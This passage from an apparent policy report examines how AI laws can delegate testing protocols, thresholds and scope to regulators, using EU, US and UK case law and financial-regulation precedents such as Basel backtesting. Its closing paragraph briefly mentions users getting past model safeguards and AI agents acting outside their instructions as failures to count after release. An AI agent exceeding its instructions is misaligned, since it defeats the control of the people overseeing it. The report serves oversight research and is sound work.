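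But a developer can weaken its framework just as quickly. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework", and it did not need any outside body's approval to drop its pause pledge. A law that only requires each developer to follow its own framework would not have prevented this, because the developer could change the framework first and then comply with the new version. Such a law may also discourage strict promises, since a developer that promises more has more ways to break the law.

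A better law would specify what every framework must contain. If an act had required a commitment to pause, Anthropic would have had to keep one, but it could still have raised the level of danger that triggers it. Someone other than the company must therefore control at least part of the trigger. Anthropic's own explanation also supports a legal requirement, because if competition makes a promise too hard for one company to keep, a rule that also binds its competitors makes it easier.

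### The cyber example, element by element

The invented cyber law began with the protocol CY-1, which gave a model one attempt at each of 40 tasks. Applying the procedure to each element of that law gives this allocation.

| Element | Text | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developers of models above a stated amount of training compute | The legislature; a minister can also adjust the figure by secondary rule |
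| Duty | Assess whether a model could give serious help to a cyberattack, and add safeguards if it could | The legislature only |
| Risk domains | Cyberattack at first, with others to follow | The regulator can add a domain by secondary rule; only the legislature can remove one named in the act |
| Minimum testing effort | At least ten attempts at each task, with tools as good as any the developer uses to report the model's abilities | The regulator, by secondary rule |
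| Protocol | CY-1, or another protocol that the regulator has accepted | A developer or outside evaluator proposes; the regulator accepts or refuses |
| Threshold | "Serious help" in the act; 20 of 40 tasks for CY-1 | The legislature for the words, the regulator for the number |
| Penalty | A maximum fine | The legislature only |

The duty and the penalty are the easiest to place. Both belong in the law itself, because neither depends on a test method and firms need certainty about both. Constitutional limits on delegation may also require the legislature to set them.

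The act should also make its scope clear, so that developers know before training whether it will apply to them. Training compute is a poor measure of danger, but developers can estimate it in advance. Any compute threshold will go out of date, so the act should say who may adjust it.

The table makes it easier to add a risk domain than to remove one. A regulator that learns of a new danger, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, should be able to add it without waiting for the legislature. Ending tests for an old danger is less urgent.

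The result departs from Schuett and colleagues on minimum testing effort. They would leave elicitation to developers because the best approach differs between models and changes quickly. That is a good argument against prescribing the best approach, but a minimum does not prescribe one. Ten attempts may become too few, but the regulator will rarely learn less from ten than from one. The requirement about tools adjusts as tools improve, because a developer that advertises a score from a strong harness could not use a weaker one for its safety tests.

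Whoever can write a good protocol should draft it, because the protocol changes every few months and a regulator would rarely find it worthwhile to draft one alone. The regulator should keep the power to reject a protocol, and passing an accepted one should create only a presumption of compliance.

The threshold has to be split between the act, which describes it in words, and secondary rules, which set the number of solved tasks, because the wording can stay valid longer than the number. Developers may know best what the number means, but they also gain the most from a high one, so the regulator should set it and review it whenever the protocol or the minimum effort changes.

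One developer's model solves about 4 of the 40 tasks with one attempt at each and about 26 with ten. Under this allocation, the single-attempt test falls short of the minimum effort, whatever the developer's own framework allows. If the regulator keeps the threshold at 20, the developer must add safeguards, and nobody has to write CY-2 to get this result. If the answers to CY-1 later leak, the regulator can strike it from the list without changing the duty or the minimum effort. The hardest remaining decision is whether 20 is the right threshold, because nothing in the protocol shows how many solved tasks amount to serious help.

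## How much a legislature may delegate

Under the invented cyber law, the regulator can set a minimum testing effort, accept or refuse protocols, fix the number of solved tasks that triggers safeguards, and add new risk domains. Whether a legislature may delegate such powers depends on its constitution. In the EU, courts annul secondary rules that make political choices, even if the rules look technical. American courts almost never find that Congress has delegated too much, but they now decide for themselves what each delegation covers. The UK Parliament can delegate any power, so the limits there are political.

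### Political choices in EU law

Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016) sets the limits on delegated acts. The legislature must decide the essential elements of a law itself and explicitly define the "objectives, content, scope and duration" of any power it delegates to the Commission.

The treaty does not define "essential". The leading judgment on its meaning is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2012). The EU's border code allowed additional surveillance measures that affected only its non-essential elements. Using that power, the Council adopted rules under which border guards at sea could stop, board and seize ships and take the people on board to another country. The Court annulled the rules because they required political choices that belong to the legislature.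 Adopting them meant weighing conflicting interests, and the guards' powers interfered seriously with fundamental rights.

This test is close to circular because it defines "essential" and "political" in terms of each other. But the two signs the Court relied on, the weighing of interests and the effect on rights, are usable. A rule about how many attempts a model gets at a task involves little weighing of interests and hardly affects anyone's rights, while a rule that bans a class of models requires weighing interests and does affect rights.

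The Court of Justice held that courts decide what is essential, on objective grounds, and rejected the Council and Commission's argument that the legislature itself decides. Parliament was also free to sue even though it had not objected to the draft rules when it had the chance, so a court can still annul a delegated act after the objection period has passed. Half of the rules were titled "guidelines" and described as non-binding, but the Court treated them as binding because guards had to follow the operational plans that contained them. A drafter who moves a political choice into a "code" or "guidance" that firms must in practice obey runs the same risk.

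A legislature does not always have to vote on a rule that affects rights. In a later case about Europol, the EU's police agency, the Court let the Council draw up the list of countries with which Europol could cooperate, even though cooperation meant sharing personal data. The legislature had set out how to use that power, and the Council only had to follow those instructions. A list of test protocols under a clear statutory purpose looks much more like the Europol list than like the border guards' powers.

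A court can annul even a purely technical rule if it defeats the purpose of the act. An EU directive required energy labels to reflect how much electricity an appliance consumes in use, but the Commission told manufacturers to test vacuum cleaners empty. The manufacturer Dyson challenged the Commission's rules. In *Dyson v Commission* (2017), the Court of Justice held that measuring consumption in use was an essential element of the directive, and the General Court annulled the rules the following year. The litigation over Euro 6 car emissions, covered in a later section, raised a similar problem. If an AI act required tests of what a capable attacker could do with a model, a protocol that allowed only one attempt and no tools might be open to the same objection.

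Implementing acts, which fall under Article 291, can spell out what a law already requires but cannot supplement it, even in non-essential respects. The line between the two is unclear. A delegated act is the safer choice if a protocol does more than describe how to perform a test, for example by setting the score above which a developer must add safeguards.

A drafter must also state how long a delegated power lasts, which could be awkward for a list that will need updating indefinitely. The European Commission's *Implementation of Article 290* (2009) argued that the treaty does not require a cut-off date, because an expiring power would force the Commission to keep proposing legislation just to renew it. The Commission has an interest in reading the treaty this way, but its practical point is a good one for AI, because a regulator whose power had expired could not remove a discredited test.

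### EU agencies and standards bodies

Lawmakers might prefer to delegate to a specialised agency rather than the Commission, since testing AI models takes unusual expertise. The traditional obstacle is *Meroni* (1958), in which the Court of Justice held that an EU institution cannot delegate wide discretionary powers to an outside body.

The Court of Justice of the European Union loosened this in 2014. After the financial crisis, the EU had given the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) power to restrict short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares and profit if the price falls. The UK argued that this gave an agency political discretion. The Court disagreed, because the law closely limited ESMA's powers, making them "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review". The Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014),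 sets out the limits. ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or stability with cross-border implications, and only if national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies, consider the effect on markets and review its measures at least every three months. The Commission could further specify what counted as a threat.

The UK also relied on Articles 290 and 291, which mention the Commission but not agencies. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU?* (2014) explains that the Court did not treat these articles as the only way to delegate power. An EU agency could therefore probably be given the power to suspend a test protocol once the test's answers had leaked, if the act specified what evidence the agency needed and whom it had to consult. The judgment gives less support for letting an agency write permanent rules,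 because ESMA's power was for emergencies.

The EU can also rely on private standards bodies, which are outside the system of delegated acts. Two judgments have made their standards look much more like law. In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), a builder sued over defective stone supplied for a youth centre in Dublin, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard. The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Firms can still choose not to follow such a standard.

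If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them, but standards bodies sell copies and claim copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), the Commission had refused to give two non-profits free copies of four standards, mainly on toy safety. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

Free access helps small developers, who would otherwise have to buy the rules that apply to them, but it creates a problem for AI tests. Models can learn published answers, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. If a harmonised standard contained the test tasks, anyone could request them. The EU's law on access to documents has an exception for public security, which might justify withholding tasks about biological weapons but probably not ordinary programming problems. A standard should therefore describe how to build and run a test, and leave the tasks in a separate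 confidential set.

### The American test and its limits

In June 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on a challenge to the American test for delegation. The case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecoms companies pay into the fund at a rate that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets every quarter. Consumers' Research, a campaign group, argued that Congress had given away its power to tax. Six of the nine justices rejected that argument in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

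Congress may give an agency discretion if the statute contains an "intelligible principle", which means it must make clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. Only two statutes have failed this test, both in 1935. One let the president ban shipments of petroleum products without any criterion for doing so, and the other let him approve codes of fair competition for trades and industries nationwide. The Supreme Court has upheld much vaguer powers than most AI bills would contain, such as the power to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health".

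The 2025 ruling's treatment of technological change is especially helpful to anyone drafting a law on AI tests. The statute describes the subsidised services as an "evolving level" that the FCC sets from time to time as technology advances. The challengers argued that this let the FCC fund whatever it liked. The Supreme Court answered that a fixed definition, such as a landline in every home, would have become obsolete long ago. The FCC could update the services because fixed criteria limited it to funding those that were essential, affordable and already widely used.

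The Court also refused to require a numerical limit. A cap of $5 trillion would meet that requirement without restraining anyone, whereas the statute's word "sufficient" bars the FCC from collecting much more than its programmes need. An AI act does not need a compute threshold to be constitutional, though one may be useful for other reasons.

The test could still become stricter. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, also titled *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), notes that commentators expected a revival of limits on delegation after four justices signalled support for one in 2019. Justice Gorsuch, who wrote the dissent that year, would require Congress to make all the relevant policy decisions and let agencies only fill in details. He dissented again in 2025, with two colleagues. Congress must give more guidance when an agency's decision will affect the whole economy than when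 it concerns a narrow technical term. According to *Notice & Comment*, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, lower courts may develop this point. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote separately that delegations to independent agencies raise substantial constitutional questions because the president does not fully control them. Congress therefore takes an extra risk if it gives rule-making powers to an independent AI regulator.

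### Who decides what the statute means

A constitutional delegation is of little use to an agency if a court reads it more narrowly than the agency does. Until 2024, the doctrine of *Chevron* deference required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright*, and courts now choose the reading they find best. But the Court recognised that Congress can expressly give an agency the power to define a term or fill in the details of a scheme. In that case, a court checks whether the agency stayed within that power and gave good reasons.

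*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, illustrates the difference with electric motors. A statute told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" but did not expressly authorize it to define the term further. In 2010 the department defined them as motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were not small. They lost because the court deferred to the department, but they would have a better chance now. A statute that refers to "frontier models" without saying who defines them would cause the same kind of dispute, with much more money at stake.

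Courts are stricter still about decisions of great economic or political significance. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make them. Suppose a statute let an agency set the "technical conditions" that decide which models need a licence, and the agency used a compute threshold for ten years. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that if the agency then added a capabilities test to catch a new kind of model that needs little compute, a court might refuse to read "technical conditions" broadly enough to allow it. The statute should therefore expressly allow the agency to change the type of measure.

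### Private test-writers in the United States

Many of the people best able to write AI tests work for private organisations such as METR, so it matters how much of the work an agency may leave to them. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. Four years later it upheld a new law under which boards of coal companies proposed prices and a government agency approved, rejected or changed them. Under these rulings, private organisations may propose AI tests to an agency, but the agency must decide which to adopt.

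The Supreme Court applied this rule generously in 2025. A private company projects the costs of the FCC's subsidy programmes and adds up the carriers' revenue forecasts. The FCC reviews the figures and publishes the rate, and then has 14 days to revise it. Consumers' Research complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the figures. The majority replied that how often an agency approves such figures does not matter, as long as nothing takes effect without its approval.

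This arrangement produces a new binding number every three months, fast enough to keep up with most of the changes to AI tests described earlier. Similar delegation in AI regulation would be somewhat harder to defend, because the FCC's rules leave the company little to decide beyond estimates, whereas writing a new test protocol involves real judgment. But the ruling suggests that the Constitution would not stop an AI regulator from approving privately written protocols just as often. A law that automatically adopted whatever protocol a private body published next would be much riskier legally.

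### Notice and comment

Ordinary rulemaking procedure is a bigger obstacle to speed. Under section 553 of title 5 of the United States Code, an agency changing a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, let the public comment, respond to the comments and publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* estimates that it takes several months to several years to get to the publication of the final rule. The White House also reviews rules of major economic significance, which typically adds several months. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro for less than five months, so a rule that named a similar test could be obsolete by the time it took effect.

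An agency may skip some or all of these steps for "good cause". The Commerce Department did so in October 2023, when it waived the 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain AI chips to China. But courts read this exception narrowly, and it is hard to present a benchmark that becomes outdated every few months as an emergency. Congress created the procedure by statute and can shorten it the same way, which would be more reliable. An AI act could keep full notice and comment for the duty's minimum requirements and allow a much shorter process for replacing a protocol. Agencies can also issue non-binding guidance without notice and comment.

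### Skeleton bills in the UK

Because British courts cannot strike down an act, Parliament may pass a framework or "skeleton" bill, which contains little except powers for ministers to make the substantive law later. Such a bill may also include Henry VIII powers, which let ministers amend acts by regulation.

The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee examines the powers in each bill. In *Democracy Denied?* (2021), the committee objected that skeleton bills ask Parliament to approve powers before ministers have settled the policy. Parliament cannot amend the regulations that later set out the policy, and it almost never rejects them. Governments have generally replied that ministers need flexibility to respond to changing circumstances.

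The two sides had the same argument over the Product Regulation and Metrology Bill of 2024, which gave ministers wide powers over product safety. The committee criticised it as a skeleton bill, and ministers answered that product rules are highly technical and have to keep up with new products. They later accepted amendments, including a duty to consult. The ministers' argument is strong for test protocols, which change every few months, but much weaker for the purpose of testing, which has not changed. The committee could therefore reasonably object to an AI bill that left the purpose to regulations.

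### Sample clauses under EU and US law

Each clause below gives a different amount of power to a regulator, which is the Commission in the EU and a federal agency in the United States. No court has ruled on these clauses, so the verdicts are judgments based on the case law.

| Power | Sample clause | EU law | US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the test protocols | The regulator shall keep a list of protocols that test whether a model could give serious help to a cyberattack, and shall replace any that no longer give reliable evidence of this. | Safe | Safe |
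| Change the compute threshold | The regulator may change the amount of training compute above which this act applies, so that the act covers the models most likely to have dangerous abilities. | Probably safe | Safe for a new number; doubtful for a new measure |
| Decide which risks are unacceptable | The regulator may decide which risks from AI models are unacceptable and ban models that pose them. | Almost certainly unlawful | Doubtful |

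The protocol clause is safe because the legislature has already made the political choice that developers must test for help with cyberattacks, and the regulator only decides how to test for it. This closely resembles the FCC's power over "evolving" services. In the EU, the legislature would still have to state how long the power lasts, and a court could annul a protocol that plainly failed to measure what the act requires, as happened in Dyson. The power to set a passing score is less technical than it looks. If the act explains what "serious help" means, the regulator can choose a number that fits the explanation. Otherwise, the regulator makes the policy by choosing the number, and an EU court might treat that choice as an essential element.

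Changing the compute threshold changes who has to obey the law. A small adjustment to keep up with cheaper training is plainly technical, but a cut that brought in hundreds of small companies would look like a political choice. The clause's stated aim of covering the models most likely to be dangerous limits such changes, and the AI Act already gives the Commission a similar power. A drafter could make the EU version safer by requiring the Commission to publish evidence about the models it wants to add.

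American law easily allows an agency to change the compute threshold, because the sample clause expressly gives it that power. But the clause mentions only compute, so an agency that switched to a test of capabilities would probably exceed its power. That becomes a problem when training compute stops being a useful measure, as an earlier measure of computing power did. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. The government had to raise the limit repeatedly, and the measure eventually became obsolete, which left the controls largely ineffective for several years. The clause should let the agency use "training compute or another measure of likely capability".

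The clause on unacceptable risks fails in the EU because it delegates the main political choice. Deciding that a risk is unacceptable means weighing safety against the benefits of a technology and the freedom to use it, and a ban could affect the rights of developers and users. The clause also gives the Commission no objective beyond its own view of what is unacceptable, although Article 290 requires an explicit objective.

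In the United States the same clause might survive, since courts have upheld powers to act in the "public interest". But in those cases the rest of the statute made the meaning of the phrase clear. Without such context, a power to ban products across a large industry begins to resemble the law on codes of fair competition that the Supreme Court struck down in 1935. The clause expressly authorises bans, which weakens a challenge under the major questions doctrine. But a court could still doubt that Congress meant so few words to cover the most valuable models in the country.

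The invented cyber law has a milder version of this problem, because its regulator can add new risk domains. The legislature can fix this by writing the criterion for adding them into the act. For example, the regulator could add a domain only if there is good evidence that models could help someone kill many people or disable essential services. The regulator would then decide whether biological weapons or attacks on power grids meet the criterion, but not how much harm is too much. An act that lets the regulator ban models should also state when a ban is justified and what less drastic measures the regulator must consider first.

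## How financial regulation delegates detail

A regulator with clear legal power to update a testing rule may still take too long to use it. Finance is a good place to measure this delay because legislatures in the EU, the UK and the United States have delegated technical detail to financial regulators for decades. New York also uses its financial regulator to oversee AI developers. The detailed rules in this section took between five weeks and two and a half years to come into force. Since the 1990s, bank regulators have also avoided prescribing a method by letting banks use their own risk models and comparing the models' predictions with the banks' actual losses.

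### The Lamfalussy system

In 2000, EU finance ministers asked a committee under Alexandre Lamfalussy, who had headed the forerunner of the European Central Bank, how to improve the regulation of securities markets. *Final Report of the Committee of Wise Men* (Lamfalussy, Herkströter and colleagues, 2001) blamed the way the EU made its laws. Every change, however technical, needed a Commission proposal and the agreement of Parliament and the Council, which took more than two years on average and longer in finance. If the law was a directive, member states then needed at least 18 months to write it into national law, so a small correction could take three and a half years. A proposed directive on company takeovers had been under discussion for 12 years.

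The committee proposed four levels, which the EU adopted. At Level 1, Parliament and the Council pass an act containing the political choices. At Level 2, the Commission adds binding technical detail, with advice from national regulators. For example, a Level 1 act would define a public offer of shares, and Level 2 rules would list what the prospectus for each type of security must contain. At Level 3, the national regulators agree on guidelines and review one another's practices, so that the same rule has the same effect in every country. At Level 4, the Commission takes enforcement action against member states that break the law.

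Lamfalussy and colleagues wanted each act to specify how far Level 2 rules could change without a new act. The drafter of an AI law must make the same decision about protocols and thresholds.

After the financial crisis of 2008, the EU set up three agencies to draft many of the Level 2 rules. One is ESMA, whose short-selling powers the Court of Justice upheld in 2014. The others cover banking and insurance. All three draft regulatory technical standards, which the Commission then adopts as delegated acts. Under the agencies' founding laws, these standards must be technical and must not involve policy choices.

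### One technical standard, step by step

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report major computer incidents. It lists criteria for deciding which incidents are major, such as how many clients an incident affects and how long it lasts, but it leaves the numbers to a technical standard. That standard, Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772, sets thresholds such as 100,000 clients or two hours' downtime of a critical service.

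| Step | Date | Months from first draft |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, with the mandate, enters into force | 16 January 2023 | −5 |
| The three agencies publish a first draft for comment | 19 June 2023 | 0 |
| Consultation closes | 11 September 2023 | 3 |
| The agencies send the Commission a final draft | 17 January 2024 | 7 |
| The Commission adopts the standard | 13 March 2024 | 9 |
| Publication in the Official Journal, after the objection period | 25 June 2024 | 12 |
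| The standard enters into force | 15 July 2024 | 13 |
| Firms must comply with DORA | 17 January 2025 | 19 |

The adoption time, T, runs from the choice of a method until the rule that names it is in force. T was 13 months counted from the first draft. The agencies revised their approach after the consultation, so T could also be counted from the final draft, which makes it six months. Parliament and the Council's objection period took up about half of those six months. This period is three months for these standards, a month longer than for most delegated acts.

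The agencies met their deadline for this standard, nobody objected, and firms had six months to prepare. The process went badly for another DORA standard, on subcontractors that support critical services. The agencies published a first draft in December 2023, but the Commission rejected their final draft in January 2025 because one article went beyond the powers granted by the act. The corrected standard came into force on 22 July 2025, more than 19 months after the first draft and six months after firms had to start complying with DORA.

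Even a 13-month adoption is slow for AI tests. SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months, so a rule that named it would have had five months of useful life left after a 13-month adoption and none after 19 months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in less time than the six months that followed the final draft.

### Too many mandates

The EU's financial laws of 2019 to 2024 gave the Commission around 430 mandates for Level 2 measures. On 1 October 2025 the Commission told the agencies that it would put off the ones it considered non-essential until at least 1 October 2027. The Commission's newsletter, *Finance news hub* (2025), put their number at 115, more than a quarter of the total.

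The European Commission's *De-prioritisation of Level 2 acts in financial services legislation* (2025) explains that a large number of secondary rules can impose costs and complexity on firms, and that Parliament and the Council need considerable resources to scrutinise them. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EC letter to AMLA & ESAs on the de-prioritisation* (2025), the Commission sorted its mandates to make these rules into those that required it to act by a fixed date, those that required it to act but set no date, and those that only allowed it to act. Where a mandate had a legal deadline, the Commission would propose to amend or repeal it when the legislation containing it next came up for revision.

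The Commission had consulted Parliament and the Council, but a letter cannot change a deadline in an act, and the Commission will miss the deadline unless the legislature amends the act in time. Courts offer a remedy, but it is slow. In 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals, which had been due two years earlier.

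Some of the postponed measures matter a great deal to the people they affect. ESG Today's *EU to Delay CSRD Sustainability Reporting Standards for non-EU Companies* reports that the list includes sustainability reporting standards for companies outside the EU. A legal commentary on LexBlog calls it a "kill-list". But the Commission's letter, as ESG Today quotes it, describes the number of measures as "a concern for stakeholders", so firms that want legal certainty do not necessarily want 430 more rules.

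In June 2026, ESMA (2026) told the Commission that it was delaying two technical standards and three sets of guidelines because a pending reform of EU financial markets law could change them or make them obsolete. One set of guidelines had been due in March 2025. ESMA also asked the Commission to consider repealing 19 mandates for recurring reports or making them optional. It argued that the reporting frequency the legislature chose years earlier is rarely still the right one.

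If an AI act required the regulator to review every test protocol once a year, the regulator would review sound protocols too often and leaked ones too late. But an agency that sets its own priorities may neglect a review that nobody is pressing for. An AI act should therefore contain few mandates but include the review of test protocols among them. The deadline for that review should depend on both the calendar and any evidence that a protocol has failed.

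### Regulators with their own rulebooks

In the UK, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets regulators make and amend binding rules themselves. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, now share this power. Before changing a rule, they must normally publish a draft with a cost-benefit analysis and consider the responses. Parliament does not vote on the rule, and no minister has to adopt it.

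For emergencies, the act also lets the Financial Conduct Authority restrict a financial product without consultation, but such a rule expires after 12 months at most. On 26 November 2019 the authority announced a temporary ban on marketing speculative mini-bonds, a type of high-risk investment, to ordinary investors. The ban took effect on 1 January 2020. During that year the authority consulted on a permanent ban, which replaced the temporary one when it expired.

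This would suit AI tests well. If someone leaked the answers to a protocol, a regulator could suspend it within weeks and then consult on a replacement. The expiry date prevents a regulator from using emergency rules to avoid consultation permanently. But banning a product is simpler than writing a test, so five weeks is more realistic for removing a bad protocol than for designing a new one.

American regulators also write their own rules, but they have been much slower. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, required nearly 400 rules. According to the law firm Davis Polk, agencies had finished just over half of them four years later. Of the 280 rules whose deadlines had passed, 127 were still unfinished, and agencies had completed some of the others late.

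The Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit, was one of the rules that missed their deadlines. Five agencies had to agree on it, and they received more than 18,000 comments. They proposed the rule in October 2011, the month the final version was due, and finished it in December 2013.

| Rule | T, from first public text to entry into force |
|---|---|
| UK temporary ban on marketing mini-bonds | 5 weeks |
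| EU thresholds for computer incidents | 13 months |
| EU standard on subcontractors | 19 months |
| US Volcker rule | Nearly 30 months |

Four cases are too few to establish how long rules take on average, and the subject of the rule explains some of the differences. But the number of bodies that had to agree probably matters a lot. One regulator could issue the mini-bond ban alone, while the EU standards passed through the agencies, the Commission, Parliament and the Council. Missed deadlines in both the EU and the United States also suggest that a deadline in an act does little by itself to speed up rulemaking.

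### Letting banks use their own models

In the 1990s, bank regulators faced a problem that closely resembles the one posed by AI testing. A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies needs enough capital to survive its losses, so a regulator has to know how large those losses could be. The large banks had built statistical models to estimate this, but the methods were still changing, and the banks understood their models far better than regulators did.

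The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors whose standards countries write into their own law, allowed banks to use these models. Its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out how supervisors would then check the results.

The models estimate value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank should exceed only rarely. For a 99% VaR,

P(loss > VaR) = 1%

If a bank's one-day VaR is $10 million, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100. Each such day is an exception, so an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average over a year of 250 trading days. Every quarter, the supervisor counts the exceptions from the latest 12 months to determine how much capital the bank must hold. The basic requirement was three times the bank's average VaR, calculated for a ten-day period, and exceptions raised that multiplier.

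| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 |

Suppose a bank has an average ten-day VaR of $100 million and records seven exceptions. Its multiplier rises from 3 to 3.65, so it must hold $365 million instead of $300 million.

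The bank might only have been unlucky. If each day is independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

where p is the true chance of an exception on any day and C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. With an accurate model, p is 1%, and seven exceptions have a probability of about 1%. If the model really covers only 97% of days, p is 3% and the probability is 14.9%. Seven exceptions are therefore about 15 times as likely under the worse model, which is strong evidence against the bank but not proof.

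The rationale for the increase of 0.65 is that it roughly corrects the model's error. Seven exceptions in 250 days mean that the model covered 97.2% of days. If losses follow a normal distribution, the 97.2% level lies 1.911 standard deviations from the mean and the 99% level lies 2.326. The bank's VaR is then too small by a factor of 2.326/1.911, or about 1.217, so the multiplier rises from 3 to 3 × 1.217, or 3.65.

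The Basel Committee used three zones because no single cutoff works well. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models, but if they raised the cutoff to seven, they would wrongly accept 37.5% of models that cover only 97% of days. In the yellow zone, the supervisor presumes that the multiplier should rise, but the bank can try to show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the multiplier is meant to rise automatically except in the most extraordinary circumstances.

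An AI law could copy this. The invented cyber law requires safeguards when a model solves 20 of 40 tasks, though a model that solves 19 is hardly safer. Instead, the regulator could require nothing below 15 tasks and safeguards above 25. Between those thresholds, the developer would have to add safeguards unless it could show that its model gives attackers no serious help. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the most about the model.

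### What replaced the 1996 rules

A VaR figure does not measure how large losses are on the worst days. If two banks each have a VaR of $10 million, and one loses $11 million in a day while the other loses $500 million, each has one exception. Under the 1996 framework, supervisors were supposed to worry more about large exceptions, but the multiplier depended only on the number of exceptions. In the financial crisis, most banks' trading losses far exceeded the capital the rules had required for them.

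The Basel Committee agreed on a replacement for VaR in 2016 and revised it in 2019. Capital now depends on expected shortfall, which banks calculate daily under the Committee's *Internal models approach*. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. It is almost equal to a 99% VaR if losses follow a normal distribution, but larger if extreme losses are more common, as they often are in markets.

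Supervisors now approve risk models for each trading desk separately. The Basel Committee requires each desk to keep passing backtests and a second test of whether the model explains the desk's profits and losses. A desk with more than 12 backtesting exceptions in a year at the 99% level loses the right to use its model and must follow a standard formula. A comparable test for AI would check whether the model a developer tested, with its tools and safeguards, behaves like the one customers use.

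The backtest has changed much less. The Basel Committee's test still compares a one-day, 99% VaR with 12 months of results. The basic multiplier is now 1.5, and seven exceptions raise it to 1.83, the same 22% increase as before. The test has lasted 30 years, while banks have repeatedly rebuilt their models, because it measures the accuracy of a prediction and does not specify how to make one.

The check drew early objections. One contributor to a *Panel Discussion* on the 1996 rules pointed out that they treat 250 trading days as 250 independent experiments. In a crisis, bad days cluster, so one mistake in a model can produce many exceptions. The same contributor thought the Basel Committee was probably right not to try to define a good model, since risk estimation had few firm rules. Schuett and colleagues make much the same argument about eliciting an AI model's abilities.

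Countries have been slow to put the replacement into national law. The PRA began consulting on a British version in November 2022 and received only nine responses to its proposals on banks' own models. In July 2025 it proposed delaying that part until January 2028, 12 years after the Basel Committee first agreed on the new approach. One reason was that other countries had not settled their own rules. A regulator that can change its rulebook in weeks may still wait for years if it fears putting its firms at a disadvantage. AI regulators are likely to face the same pressure.

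### American guidance on model risk

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and to detect fraud, and a faulty model can cause large losses. In the United States, regulators manage this risk mainly through guidance. On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their main guidance, which dated from 2011.

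The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers how banks should develop, validate and monitor models and who should be responsible for them. It prescribes no particular method, because a practice that works at one bank may fail at another. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is explicitly unenforceable, and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) confirms that supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it.

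The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the OCC calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of these systems. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that these tools still need governance and were excluded only because they change too fast for a fixed framework.

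This text stood for 15 years, even though guidance is supposed to be the easiest layer to update, and its replacement leaves out the technology that is changing fastest. The agencies could have applied the general principles to AI, since checking a model's predictions against outcomes does not depend on how the model works. Their choice suggests that a regulator unsure of the right method may prefer to publish nothing, even when the text would not be binding. If an AI act only permits a regulator to issue guidance on testing, the regulator could decide not to issue any.

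### Where the comparison with banks fails

The Basel approach depends on frequent losses. A bank learns each trading day whether its model's prediction held, so a supervisor gets 250 results a year. Catastrophic harm from AI would be very rare, and a regulator cannot wait for several cases before deciding that a developer's predictions are wrong.

Suppose a developer claims that the chance of its model causing a catastrophe is below 1% a year. To rule out a risk of 1% or more with 95% confidence, a regulator would need a clean record lasting

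ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298 years

Developers replace their models every few months. Pooling ten developers' records would cut the wait to about 30 years, but only if their models were equally risky and failed independently, which is unlikely when companies use similar methods.

A bank whose model underestimates its losses can hold more capital to cover later mistakes, but no amount of money held by an AI developer would undo an attack that killed many people. An AI regulator therefore has to act before release, based on tests that are only a proxy for real harm.

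Backtesting could still work for failures that are common and fairly harmless. Before releasing a model, a developer could predict how often users will get past its safeguards, or how often its agents will act outside their instructions. The regulator could count the failures after release and require stronger safeguards if there were too many. Millions of uses a day would produce far more data than a bank's trading results do.

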